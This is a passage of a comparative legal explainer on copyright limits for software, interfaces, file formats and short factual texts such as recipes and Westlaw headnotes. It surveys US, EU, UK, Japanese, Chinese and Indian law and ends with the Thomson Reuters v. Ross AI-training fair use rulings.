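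The Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal by two votes to one. Judge Reyna wrote that an owner can't simply declare elements protectable "because they are creative or because other choices exist". British courts, following a ruling from the European Union's highest court, had already rejected SAS's copyright claims there. SAS won about $79 million from World Programming in North Carolina for fraudulently inducing a contract and unfair trade practices.

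Judge Newman dissented, objecting that a court can also filter out too much. If it divides a work finely enough, nothing protectable will remain, since a novelist doesn't own any single word of a novel. She would have protected the selection and arrangement of the elements, and she thought courts should filter when comparing two programs, after accepting that the owner's program is protected by copyright. She also noted SAS's point that World Programming's own expert had conceded that the input formats he examined had all changed since 1976.

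The majority agreed that a selection can qualify but found that SAS had offered no evidence about its own. The decision is hard to fault on that record, although Crouch (2023), in *Federal Circuit Narrows Scope for Copyrighting Software Function*, called it controversial. Newman's warning still applies to anyone filling in a table like the one above. After the last row, the volunteer's lawyer should ask whether the combination shows any creativity that doesn't appear in the separate rows. The converter's combination shows little, because the task fixes most of the order, but a program of 50,000 lines will usually show some.

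The test is also slow and needs experts. According to Digital Law Online, a treatise on software copyright, even experts find it awkward because judges wrote it in terms unfamiliar to computer scientists. It can settle a dispute over one program, but nobody can run it on millions of files before training a model. A dataset manager is safer assuming that any substantial program contains some protected expression. Filtration matters more for outputs, when someone uses AI to produce a program that behaves like an existing one. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes a developer's claim to have done this with seven Adobe applications in 2026.

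### Commands as a method of operation

Sometimes a rival deliberately copies a functional element exactly. The spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 had 469 commands arranged in more than fifty menus and submenus, and users could store a series of commands as a macro and run it with one keystroke. Borland copied none of Lotus's code, but its competing program, Quattro, offered a virtually identical copy of the Lotus menus alongside its own so that Lotus users could switch without learning new commands or rewriting their macros.

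The trial judge ruled for Lotus because the menus could have been different. For example, "Quit" could have been "Exit", and "Copy" could have been "Clone" or "Ditto". The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, reversed. Judge Stahl (1995), in *Lotus Development Corp. v. Borland International Inc.*, held that a "method of operation" under section 102(b) is the means by which a person operates something, and that the menu commands were the means of operating Lotus 1-2-3. He compared them to the buttons on a video recorder. Once a court finds that something is a method of operation, it doesn't matter that the designer had other choices.

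Stahl thought the *Altai* test could mislead in such a case, because a court applying it would look for expression in the individual words before asking whether copyright can protect the menu at all. His rule did not apply to Lotus's code or screen displays, since Borland could let people work in the same way without copying either.

Judge Boudin agreed with the result but focused more on the consequences of a mistake. Too much protection for a novel makes later novelists move a little further from the original, while too much protection for a program can stop other people from doing a task in the most efficient way. He added that, over time, a menu's value comes to lie in the effort its users have put into learning it.

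The Supreme Court took the case and split evenly, as Quimbee's *Lotus Development Corp. v. Borland International* records. The split left Borland's victory in place but did not make Stahl's reasoning binding nationwide. The Tenth Circuit had already refused to treat a program's keying procedure as a method of operation.

### Google's copy of the Java interface

The question returned to the Supreme Court in a much larger dispute. When Google began building Android, its smartphone software, about six million programmers knew the Java language, and many of them used Java SE, a platform made by Sun Microsystems. Google discussed a licence with Sun, but the talks failed. Roughly a hundred Google engineers then spent more than three years writing Android. Google also copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java SE so that Java programmers could use Android easily. Oracle, which had acquired Sun,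 sued.

The lines belonged to an application programming interface, or API, which lets a programmer call up ready-made code for common tasks. To find the larger of two numbers, a Java programmer types `java.lang.Math.max(4, 6)`. Implementing code does the comparing, and Google wrote its own. Google copied the declaring code, which gives each task its name and its place in the library, so that the programmer's command finds the right implementing code. In the Supreme Court's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021), Justice Breyer compared this to telling a robot to fetch a recipe from a particular drawer of a particular filing cabinet and hand it to a cook. The person giving the command needs to know where the recipe is but not what is in it.

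The lower courts had repeatedly disagreed. A jury found infringement but could not agree on fair use, and in 2012 the trial judge ruled that copyright did not cover the API packages, as Judge O'Malley recounted in a later appeal. The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in 2014. A second jury then found fair use, and the Federal Circuit reversed again.

The Supreme Court ruled for Google by six votes to two. It assumed, without deciding, that copyright covered the lines Google copied, and found that all four factors favored fair use. On the nature of the work, the majority thought the declaring code was inseparable from ideas that copyright doesn't protect, and that much of its value came from the programmers who had learned it. Google's purpose was transformative because it used the lines to build a new platform for a different kind of device and took only what programmers needed to apply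 their existing skills. The amount copied was small, at 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in the API, although it included virtually all the declaring code for hundreds of tasks. On the market, the majority found that Android was not a substitute for Java SE and that enforcing the copyright would have discouraged new programs.

FindKnowDo's *Google's Use of Oracle's Java API Is "Fair Use"* quotes Justice Thomas's objection that, by skipping copyrightability, the majority "disregards half the relevant statutory text". The decision is of limited help to someone who copies whole programs, because much of its reasoning depended on how little Google took and why it needed those particular lines.

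### When to judge merger

Suppose the volunteer's date converter becomes popular, and archives across the country set their catalogues to flag any date marked "merry". A rival converter has to print "merry" as well, or those catalogues won't flag its doubtful dates. When the volunteer chose the word, he could have used "tipsy" or the number 2 instead. Whether "merry" has merged with its function depends on whether a court considers the choices open to the volunteer when he wrote the program or those open to the rival now.

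In its 2014 Oracle decision, the Federal Circuit judged merger by the choices Sun had when it wrote the code. Sun could have named and arranged its tasks in many ways, so the court found no merger. The government's lawyers later told the Supreme Court that this was correct, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Oracle America v. Google*. Thomas agreed in his dissent, reasoning that Oracle had innumerable ways to write the lines even though Google may have had only one way to copy them. An earlier court, ruling against a company that cloned Apple's software, had dismissed compatibility as a commercial aim with no bearing on merger. The main argument for this side is that copyright begins when the author writes. If merger could arise later, the most successful interfaces would lose protection because of their popularity.

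Google argued that courts should assess merger at the time of copying. Its lawyer opened the Supreme Court hearing by saying that merger settled the case, because Oracle had a copyright but no patent, so the public had the right to Java SE's function. The trial judge had reasoned similarly in 2012 that, under the rules of Java, anyone offering the same task under the same name has to write the same declaration.

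*Baker v. Selden* gives some support to the view that functional constraints should be judged at the time of copying. Selden could surely have ruled his ledger differently when he designed it, yet the Court asked what other people needed to use his system. Boudin's point about users' investment also concerns the time of copying. The compatibility factor in *Altai* helps a copier less than it first appears to, because Walker was describing outside programs that had limited the owner's choices. The volunteer's catalogue format passes that test, but the word "merry" fails it because nothing outside the program dictated the word when he wrote it.

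The Supreme Court did not resolve the disagreement, but it took the rival's needs into account under fair use by giving weight to the effort programmers had put into learning Java. Fair use helps a copier less than merger would, because each copier has to prove it on its own facts, while merger would free the word "merry" for everyone. A chatbot that writes code to fit an existing interface will often have to repeat the interface's declarations exactly, so the company that runs it and the customer who ships the code would both rather win on merger.

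## How the line is drawn outside the United States

In the European Union, a statute settles much of what American judges have worked out case by case. *Directive 2009/24/EC on the legal protection of computer programs* (2009), known as the Software Directive, requires member states to protect programs as literary works. Article 1(2) protects a program's expression but not the ideas and principles beneath any part of it, "including those which underlie its interfaces". A recital, one of the introductory clauses that courts use to interpret a directive, also excludes logic, algorithms and programming languages to the extent that they consist of ideas and principles. The directive replaced one from 1991 and kept its wording on these points, so rulings on the earlier directive still apply.

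Most of those rulings come from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A national court sends it questions about EU law, then decides the case by applying the answers to the facts.

### What counts as a program's expression

In the CJEU case *Bezpečnostní softwarová asociace* (2010), a Czech association wanted to administer software copyrights collectively, including rights in graphic user interfaces. The court held that source code and object code are a program's expression because copying them reproduces the program, which lets a computer perform its task. Copying an interface's windows and menus reproduces only the means of using the program, so the interface falls outside the Software Directive.

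An interface can be protected as a work in its own right under the EU's 2001 copyright directive if it is original. The Court of Justice excluded components from this protection if their technical function dictates their form, because there are then so few ways to carry out the idea that idea and expression become "indissociable". American lawyers would call this merger, but EU law treats it as part of the test for originality.

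The CJEU ruled on SAS's European claim against World Programming in *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012). World Programming had bought copies of a learning edition of SAS's software, watched how it behaved and written its own system to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The English High Court had found no evidence that the company ever saw SAS's source code. The CJEU held that a program's functionality, its programming language and the format of its data files are not forms of expression of the program. It reasoned that copyright in functionality would let owners monopolise ideas "to the detriment of technological progress and industrial development".

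The judges limited their ruling. A rival who used the source code for the language or the file format to build similar elements would probably be reproducing part of the program. The language and the formats might also qualify as ordinary works under the 2001 directive. In *The scope of computer program protection after SAS*, Gervais and Derclaye (2012) read the judgment as protecting interfaces only so far as they represent the author's creative choices.

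The part of the ruling on SAS's user manual bears most directly on a chatbot that explains software. Keywords, commands, options and default settings are not intellectual creations individually. But an author can be creative in choosing, ordering and combining them, so a rival manual or even a rival program might infringe by reproducing that combination. The Court left the English judges to decide whether this had happened.

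The CJEU's *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe* (2024) narrowed the definition further. Datel sold add-ons for Sony's PlayStation Portable that let players of the racing game *MotorStorm: Arctic Edge* use the booster without limit and pick drivers they would otherwise have had to unlock. Datel's software changed values that the game kept in the console's memory while running, but not the game's code. The Court held that those values are not expression, because nobody could reproduce the game from them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then ruled against Sony in July 2025 (official headnote in the German legal journal *Betriebs-Berater*, 2025).

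The Court also described protection as limited to the literal expression of the program in its source and object code. Read strictly, that excludes the structural elements that American courts examine under *Altai*. This reading may go too far, since nobody in the Sony case had copied any structure, and the directive also covers preparatory design material and gives the owner control over translation and adaptation. A programmer who rewrites a long Python program line by line in JavaScript is translating it.

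Judges still disagree about what counts as code. According to the law firm TCI's *Ad‑blockers infringing, cheat software not*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered that bytecode, an intermediate form that a browser turns into object code, might qualify as a program. That title overstates the result, because the judges sent the ad-blocker case back for a new hearing. Originality can also be hard to establish for programs as short as the volunteer's date converter. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne did not presume it for online calculators made of a few lines of JavaScript, so the owner had to prove it.

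### The rights to observe and to decompile

The Software Directive limits an owner's power to stop people from finding the ideas that copyright leaves free. Under Article 5(3), anyone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test it to work out its underlying ideas and principles, provided they do so while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program as they are entitled to. Article 8 voids contract terms to the contrary.

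The CJEU considered that rule in SAS, where World Programming had gone beyond a learning-edition licence that allowed only non-production use. The court held that an owner can't rely on the licence to stop a licensee from studying the program through acts the licence permits, or through the loading and running needed to use it, as long as the licensee doesn't infringe the owner's copyright in doing so.

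Decompilation means turning object code back into something like source code. It involves copying and translating the code, so it would normally infringe. Article 6 permits it where it is indispensable for interoperability, that is, for getting an independently written program to exchange information with other programs.

Suppose the volunteer's archive buys a commercial catalogue program, and his converter has to write files that the catalogue can open. He can start by observing which sample files the catalogue accepts. If that fails and the vendor hasn't made the format available, he may decompile the part of the catalogue that reads files, but not parts his converter doesn't need, such as the search engine. He may share what he learns only where that is necessary for his converter to work with the catalogue, and he may not use it to write a program substantially similar in expression to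 the catalogue.

The permission does not apply if the vendor has already published the format, because the information is then readily available. Published formats are easy to work from, so losing the permission causes little hardship. Guadamuz reports that PhotoCraft, one of the 2026 replacements for Adobe's programs, relies on Adobe's published specification for PSD files.

In 2021 the CJEU also allowed a lawful buyer to decompile a program to correct errors in it. Copying software in bulk for analysis falls under the text and data mining exceptions, and none of these rights generally permits it.

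### Bicycles, cheese and recipes

The EU applies a single test of originality to practical works other than programs. The fullest account of that test comes from a dispute over a folding bicycle. Brompton had sold its bicycle in the same form since 1987, and its patent had expired. A competitor sold one that looked very similar and folded into the same three positions. A Belgian judge asked whether copyright could cover a shape that the folding mechanism seemed to require.

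The CJEU's *Brompton Bicycle* (2020) allows copyright in a functional shape if the designer made free and creative choices that reflect his personality, but not if technical function alone dictated the shape. Brompton had argued that other shapes could fold the same way, but the Court held that this proves only that the designer had a choice. Wolters Kluwer's *The CJEU decision in Brompton Bicycle* welcomes the ruling as a rejection of the "multiplicity of shapes" theory. Judge Becker's reasoning in *Whelan*, that a program's structure is expression if rivals can manage with another, would fail for the same reason, since an engineer who picks the fastest of five possible structures has not made a creative choice.

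The Court also told the Belgian judge to consider the circumstances when the bicycle was designed and to ignore later, external ones. In the EU, then, the relevant time is when the work was created, a point on which the judges in the Oracle litigation disagreed. The volunteer's word "merry" therefore doesn't become free to use because archives adopted it. His rival would still win, because a single word is not an intellectual creation and a program's data format is not part of its expression.

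The EU has also rejected copyright in flavour. Levola, which owned the rights to Heksenkaas, a Dutch dip of cream cheese and herbs, sued the maker of a similar product. In *Levola v Smilde* (2018), the CJEU held that a work must be identifiable with "sufficient precision and objectivity". Taste doesn't meet that standard because it depends on the eater's age, habits and surroundings, and no technical method can yet identify it precisely. National courts can't protect it under their own copyright law either. Buccafusco's idea that the dish itself is the cook's work therefore doesn't extend to flavour in the EU. The look of a dish might be protected, because people can identify it by sight.

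The most direct EU statement on recipes is in Advocate General Wathelet's non-binding opinion in the cheese case. He wrote that copyright may cover the form in which a cook expresses a recipe, if it is original, but not the recipe itself. In *Infopaq* (2009), a Danish case about newspaper cuttings, the Court held that copying even eleven words could infringe copyright if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation. The blogger's eighteen-word sentence about her leeks is therefore not too short to be protected.

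German law has no special rule for recipe texts, so the general rule for writing applies. According to lecture notes from the University of Greifswald (2025), copyright covers the specific form of a text that is a personal intellectual creation, but not the facts in it. It would therefore protect the blogger's story and probably her remark about salting. German courts have traditionally expected more creativity from practical texts than from literature. That is hard to reconcile with a single EU test, but a judge might still apply the stricter standard to her steps.

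Under section 23 of the German Copyright Act, a new work needs no permission if it keeps a sufficient distance from the work it used. A regional court applied this rule to rewritten versions of a publisher's articles, in a case recorded in Bavaria's legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2026). It found that some passages were not personal creations and that the rewritten articles were distant enough from the originals. This was a lower court's ruling about journalism, but the reasoning also suits a chatbot that restates a cooking method in its own words.

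As in the United States, photographs are the most clearly protected part of a recipe page. In *marions-kochbuch.de* (2009), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held a recipe platform liable for photographs that its users had uploaded from the rival cookery site of that name. German law protects even photographs that involve no creativity, though for a shorter time, so a blogger wouldn't have to show that hers were creative.

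### Britain

English judges had declined to protect program behaviour by copyright before the CJEU did. In *Navitaire v. easyJet* (2004), easyJet had replaced its booking system with one that looked and worked much the same to its staff, although the new system's programmers never saw the old source code. Mr Justice Pumfrey rejected the claims over the system's commands and "business logic", but he found that some of the graphic screens infringed copyright as artistic works.

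Pumfrey explained the point with the example of a chef who perfects a pudding and writes down the recipe. A competitor tastes the pudding, works out by trial and error how to make it, and writes his own recipe. Pumfrey thought the competitor's recipe did not infringe, even though both recipes produced the same dish. The analogy fits less well for a chatbot trained on the first chef's recipe, because the competitor had only tasted the pudding.

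*Nova v. Mazooma* (2007) was about arcade pool games that shared features such as a pulsing power meter and a line showing where the ball would go. The Court of Appeal held that these similarities were too general to be a substantial part of Nova's program. Lord Justice Jacob added that copyright doesn't protect some of the skill that goes into a work, the obvious example being the skill of inventing something.

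In *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2013), the English High Court followed the CJEU's answers to the questions it had referred. According to vLex's *English High Court Applies European Software Ruling In SAS v WPL*, functionality, programming languages and file formats are free to copy. SAS won only a limited claim that World Programming's manual had reproduced wording from SAS's manual. The Court of Appeal upheld the result later that year.

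Britain has kept most of this since leaving the EU. Section 50BA of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 contains the observation right and overrides contract terms that restrict it, and the Act also includes a decompilation right. In *THJ Systems v. Sheridan* (2023), the Court of Appeal confirmed that the test is still whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation. It found that charts displayed by an options-trading program met this test, but with so little creativity that only a close copy would infringe. The Sony ruling came after Brexit, so English courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

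British law differs more sharply on objects. The IPKat's *The CJEU Brompton Bicycle case* (2020) explains that the 1988 Act gives a functional product copyright only if it is a "work of artistic craftsmanship". Brompton could therefore have copyright in its folding bicycle in Belgium but not in Britain, where it would have to argue that the bicycle meets that test.

### Japan, China and India

Japan's Copyright Act has the plainest exclusions. Article 10(3) doesn't protect the programming languages, rules or algorithms used to write programs, and the Act defines each term. A rule is a special convention about how a particular program uses a language, in practice an interface or communication protocol. An algorithm is a way of combining instructions to the computer. Code that follows a rule or carries out an algorithm can still be protected if it is creative.

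Article 2 of Japan's Copyright Act requires a work to be a creative expression of thoughts or feelings. In 2001, Japan's Supreme Court compared a television programme about the folk song *Esashi Oiwake* with an earlier book on the subject, and held that a later work doesn't adapt an earlier one if the two share only ideas, facts or uncreative expression. Under that rule, a recipe's quantities and bare steps would be free to copy.

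China's *Regulations on Computer Software Protection*, which the State Council last revised in 2013, do not protect the ideas, processing procedures, operating methods and mathematical concepts used in developing software. Article 29 also codifies merger, so a developer's program doesn't infringe if it resembles an existing one because only a limited number of expressions were available. Because the article describes the later developer's position, a Chinese court could reasonably assess the choices available when that developer wrote the program, as Google wanted American courts to do. The wording doesn't settle the point, though, and a court might still ask what choices the first developer had.

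Chinese courts have also ruled on file formats. Jingdiao, a Beijing maker of engraving machines, had its software save files in an encrypted format that only its own machines were meant to read. A Shanghai company, Naikai, wrote software that could open them. The court found no infringement, because Jingdiao had designed the format to tie customers to its machines rather than to protect its copyright. The Supreme People's Court later published the decision as a guiding case, which lower courts must take into account in similar disputes.

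India's Copyright Act of 1957 has no general clause excluding ideas from protection, so judges have supplied that rule. The leading case is *R.G. Anand v. Delux Films* (1978), in which a playwright sued the makers of a film that, like his play, was about regional prejudice obstructing a marriage, and lost. The Supreme Court held that nobody owns an idea, theme, plot or historical fact, and asked whether someone who had seen both works would have an unmistakable impression that the second was a copy.

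The Indian Act treats programs as literary works. Section 52 allows a lawful user to study how a program functions and to obtain information needed for interoperability when it isn't otherwise readily available. But India has no equivalent of Japan's list of exclusions, so an argument over an interface would have to rest on principles from a case about a play. That case's test of overall impression suits software poorly, because two accounting programs can give a very similar impression when both follow the same tax rules.

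### Where the same dispute comes out differently

The litigation between SAS and World Programming shows the clearest divergence, because American and European courts judged the same conduct. Both rejected the copyright claim, but the federal appeals court in Richmond upheld SAS's claim that World Programming had broken the licence's ban on reverse engineering. In England, the observation right overrode the licence to the extent that it stopped World Programming from studying the program. In 2018 the High Court in London refused to enforce SAS's North Carolina award, partly because doing so would have undermined that right.

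A company in Google's position might do worse in Europe. World Programming never handled SAS's code, whereas Google copied Java SE's declaring code, and the CJEU warned in the SAS case against using a rival's source code to recreate its language or format. The EU also has no general defence like fair use, so Google would have had to show that the declarations were unprotected, perhaps because they expressed nothing beyond the interface's ideas or left no room for creative choice. In Japan, it could have pointed to copyright law's exclusion for rules.

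Short passages are safer to copy in the United States than in the European Union. An American judge might find that copying the blogger's two sentences about salting is too minor to infringe. After *Infopaq*, a European judge would ask only whether those sentences express her own creativity, and they probably do.

In the table, "free" means copyright doesn't cover the element. Other rights can still restrict its use, including a database right in the EU and Britain.

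| | Ingredient list | Recipe prose | Source code | Program behaviour | Interface | File format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Free: *Publications International* | Protected if expressive: *Publications International* | Protected after filtration: *Altai* | Free: section 102(b) | Unsettled, but copying may be fair use: *Google v. Oracle* | Probably free: section 102(b) |
| European Union | Free: Advocate General in CJEU, *Levola* | Protected if creative: *Infopaq* | Protected: European Union, Software Directive, Article 1 | Free: CJEU, *SAS* | Underlying ideas free: Software Directive, Article 1(2). Screens may be works: CJEU, Czech case | Not program expression, though possibly a work: CJEU, *SAS* |
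| Britain | Free: idea-expression line, as in *Navitaire* | Protected if original: 1988 Act, section 3 | Protected: 1988 Act, section 3 | Free: *Navitaire*, *Nova* | Commands free, screens may be protected: *Navitaire*, *THJ* | Free: English High Court, *SAS* |
| Japan | Free: Copyright Act, Article 2 | Protected if creative: Article 2 | Protected if creative: Article 10(1) | Free: Article 10(3) | Rules free: Article 10(3) | Probably free: Article 10(3) |
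| China | Free: Copyright Law, Article 3 (no originality) | Protected if original: Article 3 | Protected: Software Regulations | Free: Software Regulations, Article 6 | Probably free: Articles 6 and 29 | Free to read: Jingdiao guiding case |
| India | Free: *R.G. Anand* | Protected if original: Copyright Act, section 13 | Protected: section 2(o) | Probably free: *R.G. Anand* | Unsettled, but users may obtain the information: section 52 | Unsettled, but users may obtain the information: section 52 |

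## Short factual texts: the Westlaw headnotes and published technical standards

Anyone may copy ingredient lists in all six jurisdictions because they leave the writer almost no choices. But American judges have held that copyright protects one-sentence summaries of court rulings, even though a good summary only reports what the judge decided. The case in which they did so also produced the first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training.

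Judges' opinions have no copyright, so anyone may reprint them. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, adds headnotes written by its own editors above each opinion. Each headnote states one point of law and links to the passage it summarises.

Under the guidelines Judge Montgomery-Reeves described in her Third Circuit opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), editors try to keep a headnote under 800 characters and include only the essential facts. They generally follow the court's language, but each headnote must also make sense to a reader who doesn't have the opinion. An editor who follows the court's language adds little of her own, while one who supplies missing context has to decide what to add, so the guidelines give both sides some support.

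Suppose a court has to decide whether a tenant broke his lease by keeping bees on his balcony. The opinion says:

> The lease forbids pets, but that word does not cover Mr. Tolliver's forty thousand bees. A pet is an animal that a person keeps for its company. Mr. Tolliver kept the bees for honey, and nobody in this case, including him, claims to have kept them for company.

The Westlaw dispute was over whether a publisher can own the copyright in a short, accurate sentence that an editor might write, such as "A lease clause forbidding pets does not forbid bees kept for honey."

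### What Ross took from Westlaw

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence after entering a competition run by IBM. Their search engine took a legal question in plain language and returned passages from about ten million judicial opinions, without generating any text of its own.

Ross needed training examples of questions with good and bad answers. Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, and Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* says Ross got around the refusal by hiring another company, LegalEase Solutions. LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, for a total of at least 100,000 passages. The drafters labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions because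 the headnotes made the questions easy to frame.

For the bee case, a drafter could have turned the headnote into "Does a lease clause forbidding pets forbid bees kept for honey?" The "great" passage would be the judge's remarks about company and honey. A "good" one might come from a case about a guard dog, a "topical" one from a neighbour's complaint about a hive, and an "irrelevant" one from a quarrel over a parking space. The program learned from thousands of such memos which passages answer which questions.

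The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so Ross got both an editor's wording and an editor's judgement about which passage supported it. The judgement was probably more useful to a search engine. But it is hard to own the fact that a passage supports a proposition, and the courts' rulings concerned the wording.

In its request for an appeal, ROSS Intelligence (2025) stressed that it had used only about 21,000 of more than 28 million headnotes (0.076%) and that none of them appeared in any answer. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross closed its service the next year and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

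### The trial judge changes his mind

Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge, heard this case as the trial judge in Delaware. In September 2023 he left both originality and fair use to a jury, and he thought then that a headnote's originality depended on how much its text overlapped with the opinion's. Two days before the trial he postponed it and asked for new arguments. In February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters on most points and acknowledged that he had been wrong earlier (Bibas, 2025, *Memorandum Opinion*).

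He now compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes a copyrightable work by choosing what to cut from an uncopyrightable block of marble. On this view, even a headnote copied word for word is original, because the editor chose those few words from the whole opinion.

Bibas didn't go that far in his judgment. An expert for Ross had said that the memo questions matching 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared the texts himself and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of the headnotes. He didn't think he needed an expert for this, since he was "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes" (quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit).

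The comparison is good evidence of copying, because a question that matches Westlaw's sentence and not the judge's probably came from Westlaw. It is weaker evidence of originality. Rural's fictitious telephone listings proved that Feist had copied them, and Rural still lost. The finding of originality therefore rests mostly on the analogy between an editor and a sculptor, which is not close. An editor who wants an accurate headnote has to cut the opinion down to what the judge decided, while a sculptor can carve whatever she likes. Bibas also described the editor's selection as expressing her idea of which point of law matters, and copyright does not protect ideas.

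Ross also argued merger and scènes à faire. Bibas rejected merger because there are many ways to state a point of law, and scènes à faire because nothing about a judicial opinion requires a publisher to add headnotes. The second answer seems to miss part of the argument, since anyone who does write a headnote for the bee case will have to mention the lease and the bees.

### One holding in five wordings

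The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the undisputed evidence showed a "creative spark" in the headnotes, and the panel also rejected the merger defence.

Ross's supporters had argued that an accurate summary of a holding leaves no room for authorship. Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025) summarises a brief for six legal research platforms, which pointed out that a headnote is meant to describe a single point of law faithfully and that editors copy many of them verbatim. Ross told the court that the headnotes had no copyright and that its use of them had increased access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025).

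Thomson Reuters answered that its editors make creative choices about wording and context (Practice Source, *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*). At the June hearing, the judges spent much of their time on fair use instead, asking whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative (Ritti and Whitford, *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, 2026).

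Here are five accurate headnotes for the bee case, with what each side could say about them.

| Headnote | For Ross | For Thomson Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| "A pet is an animal that a person keeps for its company." | The judge wrote it | The editor picked it out of the whole opinion |
| "A lease clause forbidding pets does not forbid bees kept for honey." | Every important word is unavoidable | The editor could have started with the tenant or the bees |
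| "Bees that a tenant keeps for honey are not 'pets' under a lease." | The same words in another order | There was more than one way to say it |
| "A tenant who kept 40,000 bees on his balcony for honey did not breach a lease clause forbidding pets." | All the facts come from the opinion | Another editor would have left out the balcony |
| "Whether an animal is a pet under a lease depends on the tenant's reason for keeping it, whatever its species." | It states a legal rule, and nobody owns those | The judge never stated the rule this way |

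Whether these wordings merge with their idea depends on how broadly a court defines the idea. If the idea is whatever the court in the bee case said about pets, there are at least five ways to express it, so there is no merger. If it is the exact point that a ban on pets doesn't cover bees kept for honey, the two shortest statements of it are nearly the only ones possible. Judge Becker faced the same difficulty in *Whelan* when he treated a program's whole purpose as its idea.

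The narrower definition is more convincing for the plainest headnotes. A lawyer who had never opened Westlaw could write the twelve-word sentence after reading the opinion, and it is hard to see what Thomson Reuters added to it. The headnote with the balcony has a stronger claim to copyright, since the editor chose which facts to keep. The last one has the strongest claim of the five, although copyright would cover only its phrasing, and anyone could state the same rule in other words. Ross's memo questions usually didn't reword the rule. Turning a headnote into a question keeps nearly all of its words, and even thin protection covers copying that close.

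A court that examined the 2,243 headnotes one at a time might therefore have separated the protected from the unprotected, as courts do when they filter software. Neither Bibas nor the Third Circuit did so, and both treated the headnotes as original as a matter of law. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the appeals court got merger wrong. The organisation represents writers who want to reach as many readers as possible, so it isn't hostile to authors as such.

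Two reasonable arguments support copyright in the headnotes. First, the Supreme Court accepted in *Callaghan v. Myers* (1888) that a law reporter could have copyright in the headnotes he wrote, although it had not yet set out the originality test in *Feist*. Second, LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival, has its own headnotes for the same opinions and takes much of their language directly from the court. A competitor can evidently index American case law without Westlaw's sentences, which is some evidence that Thomson Reuters' copyright doesn't stop others from using the law itself.

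The Third Circuit's older decisions, including *Whelan*, also favoured owners. In the case about cloned Apple software, the court dismissed compatibility as merely a commercial aim. Montgomery-Reeves quoted *Whelan* in her introduction, but only for the general point that courts apply old principles to new technology.

The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware and can be sued there. One-line abstracts, case digests and summaries of medical papers may be protected by copyright even if they are short and accurate. The underlying facts remain free to use, so a dataset manager's safer course is to have someone write new summaries from the original documents.

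### Why the copying was not fair use

Ross's tool is a very clear example of intermediate copying. It was trained on memos that drew on the headnotes, but users saw only public-domain text. Bibas still rejected Ross's fair use defence as a matter of law. Two of the four factors favoured Ross, because the headnotes were not very creative and none of them reached the public. He gave more weight to the other two, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market.

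On the purpose factor of fair use, Bibas found that Ross's use was not transformative because the headnotes had served as a shortcut to a rival research product. Ross relied on earlier decisions that had excused software companies for copying a rival's code on the way to a new product. Bibas distinguished those cases because the companies had to copy the code to reach the unprotected ideas inside it. Ross did not need to copy the headnotes, since the judicial opinions were public and LegalEase's lawyers could have written their questions from the opinions.

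Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, finds this conclusion puzzling. When Bibas considered the amount taken, he accepted that Ross's output didn't reproduce the headnotes, and Sag thinks that should also have counted towards transformation.

The disagreement is over which of Ross's purposes a court should compare with Westlaw's. A lawyer reads a headnote to learn what a case decided. Ross's program processed a question derived from the headnote to learn how questions and passages fit together, and nobody read the memo for legal information. The purposes look different if the court compares these uses, but nearly the same if it compares the finished products, which both help lawyers find cases. The Third Circuit took the second approach. Montgomery-Reeves held that Ross had aspired to be a direct competitor and had used the headnotes for "a highly similar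 purpose". Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, says the panel found the use only minimally transformative, which is slightly more favorable to Ross than Bibas's finding.

It was easy to prove that Ross competed with Westlaw. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters had also already used its headnotes to train an AI search function, WestSearch Plus, which was what Ross wanted to do with them.

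The market argument is harder to make than it looks from these facts. If LegalEase had written all 25,000 questions from scratch, Ross would lawfully have had much the same product and taken much the same customers. Thomson Reuters's loss from the copying itself was closer to a licence fee. Bibas counted Ross's harm to the potential market for AI training data. Critics call this kind of reasoning circular, because every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee if the law requires a licence. It is less circular here because Ross had asked for a licence and been refused, but the refusal also shows that Thomson Reuters wasn't selling one.

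The Third Circuit noted that Ross's system was "not a generative AI", meaning it returned existing passages and created no new expression. Thomson Reuters had asked the judges to rule only on the Westlaw facts, not on AI training in general. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists two other differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: the headnotes have little creativity, and Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner.

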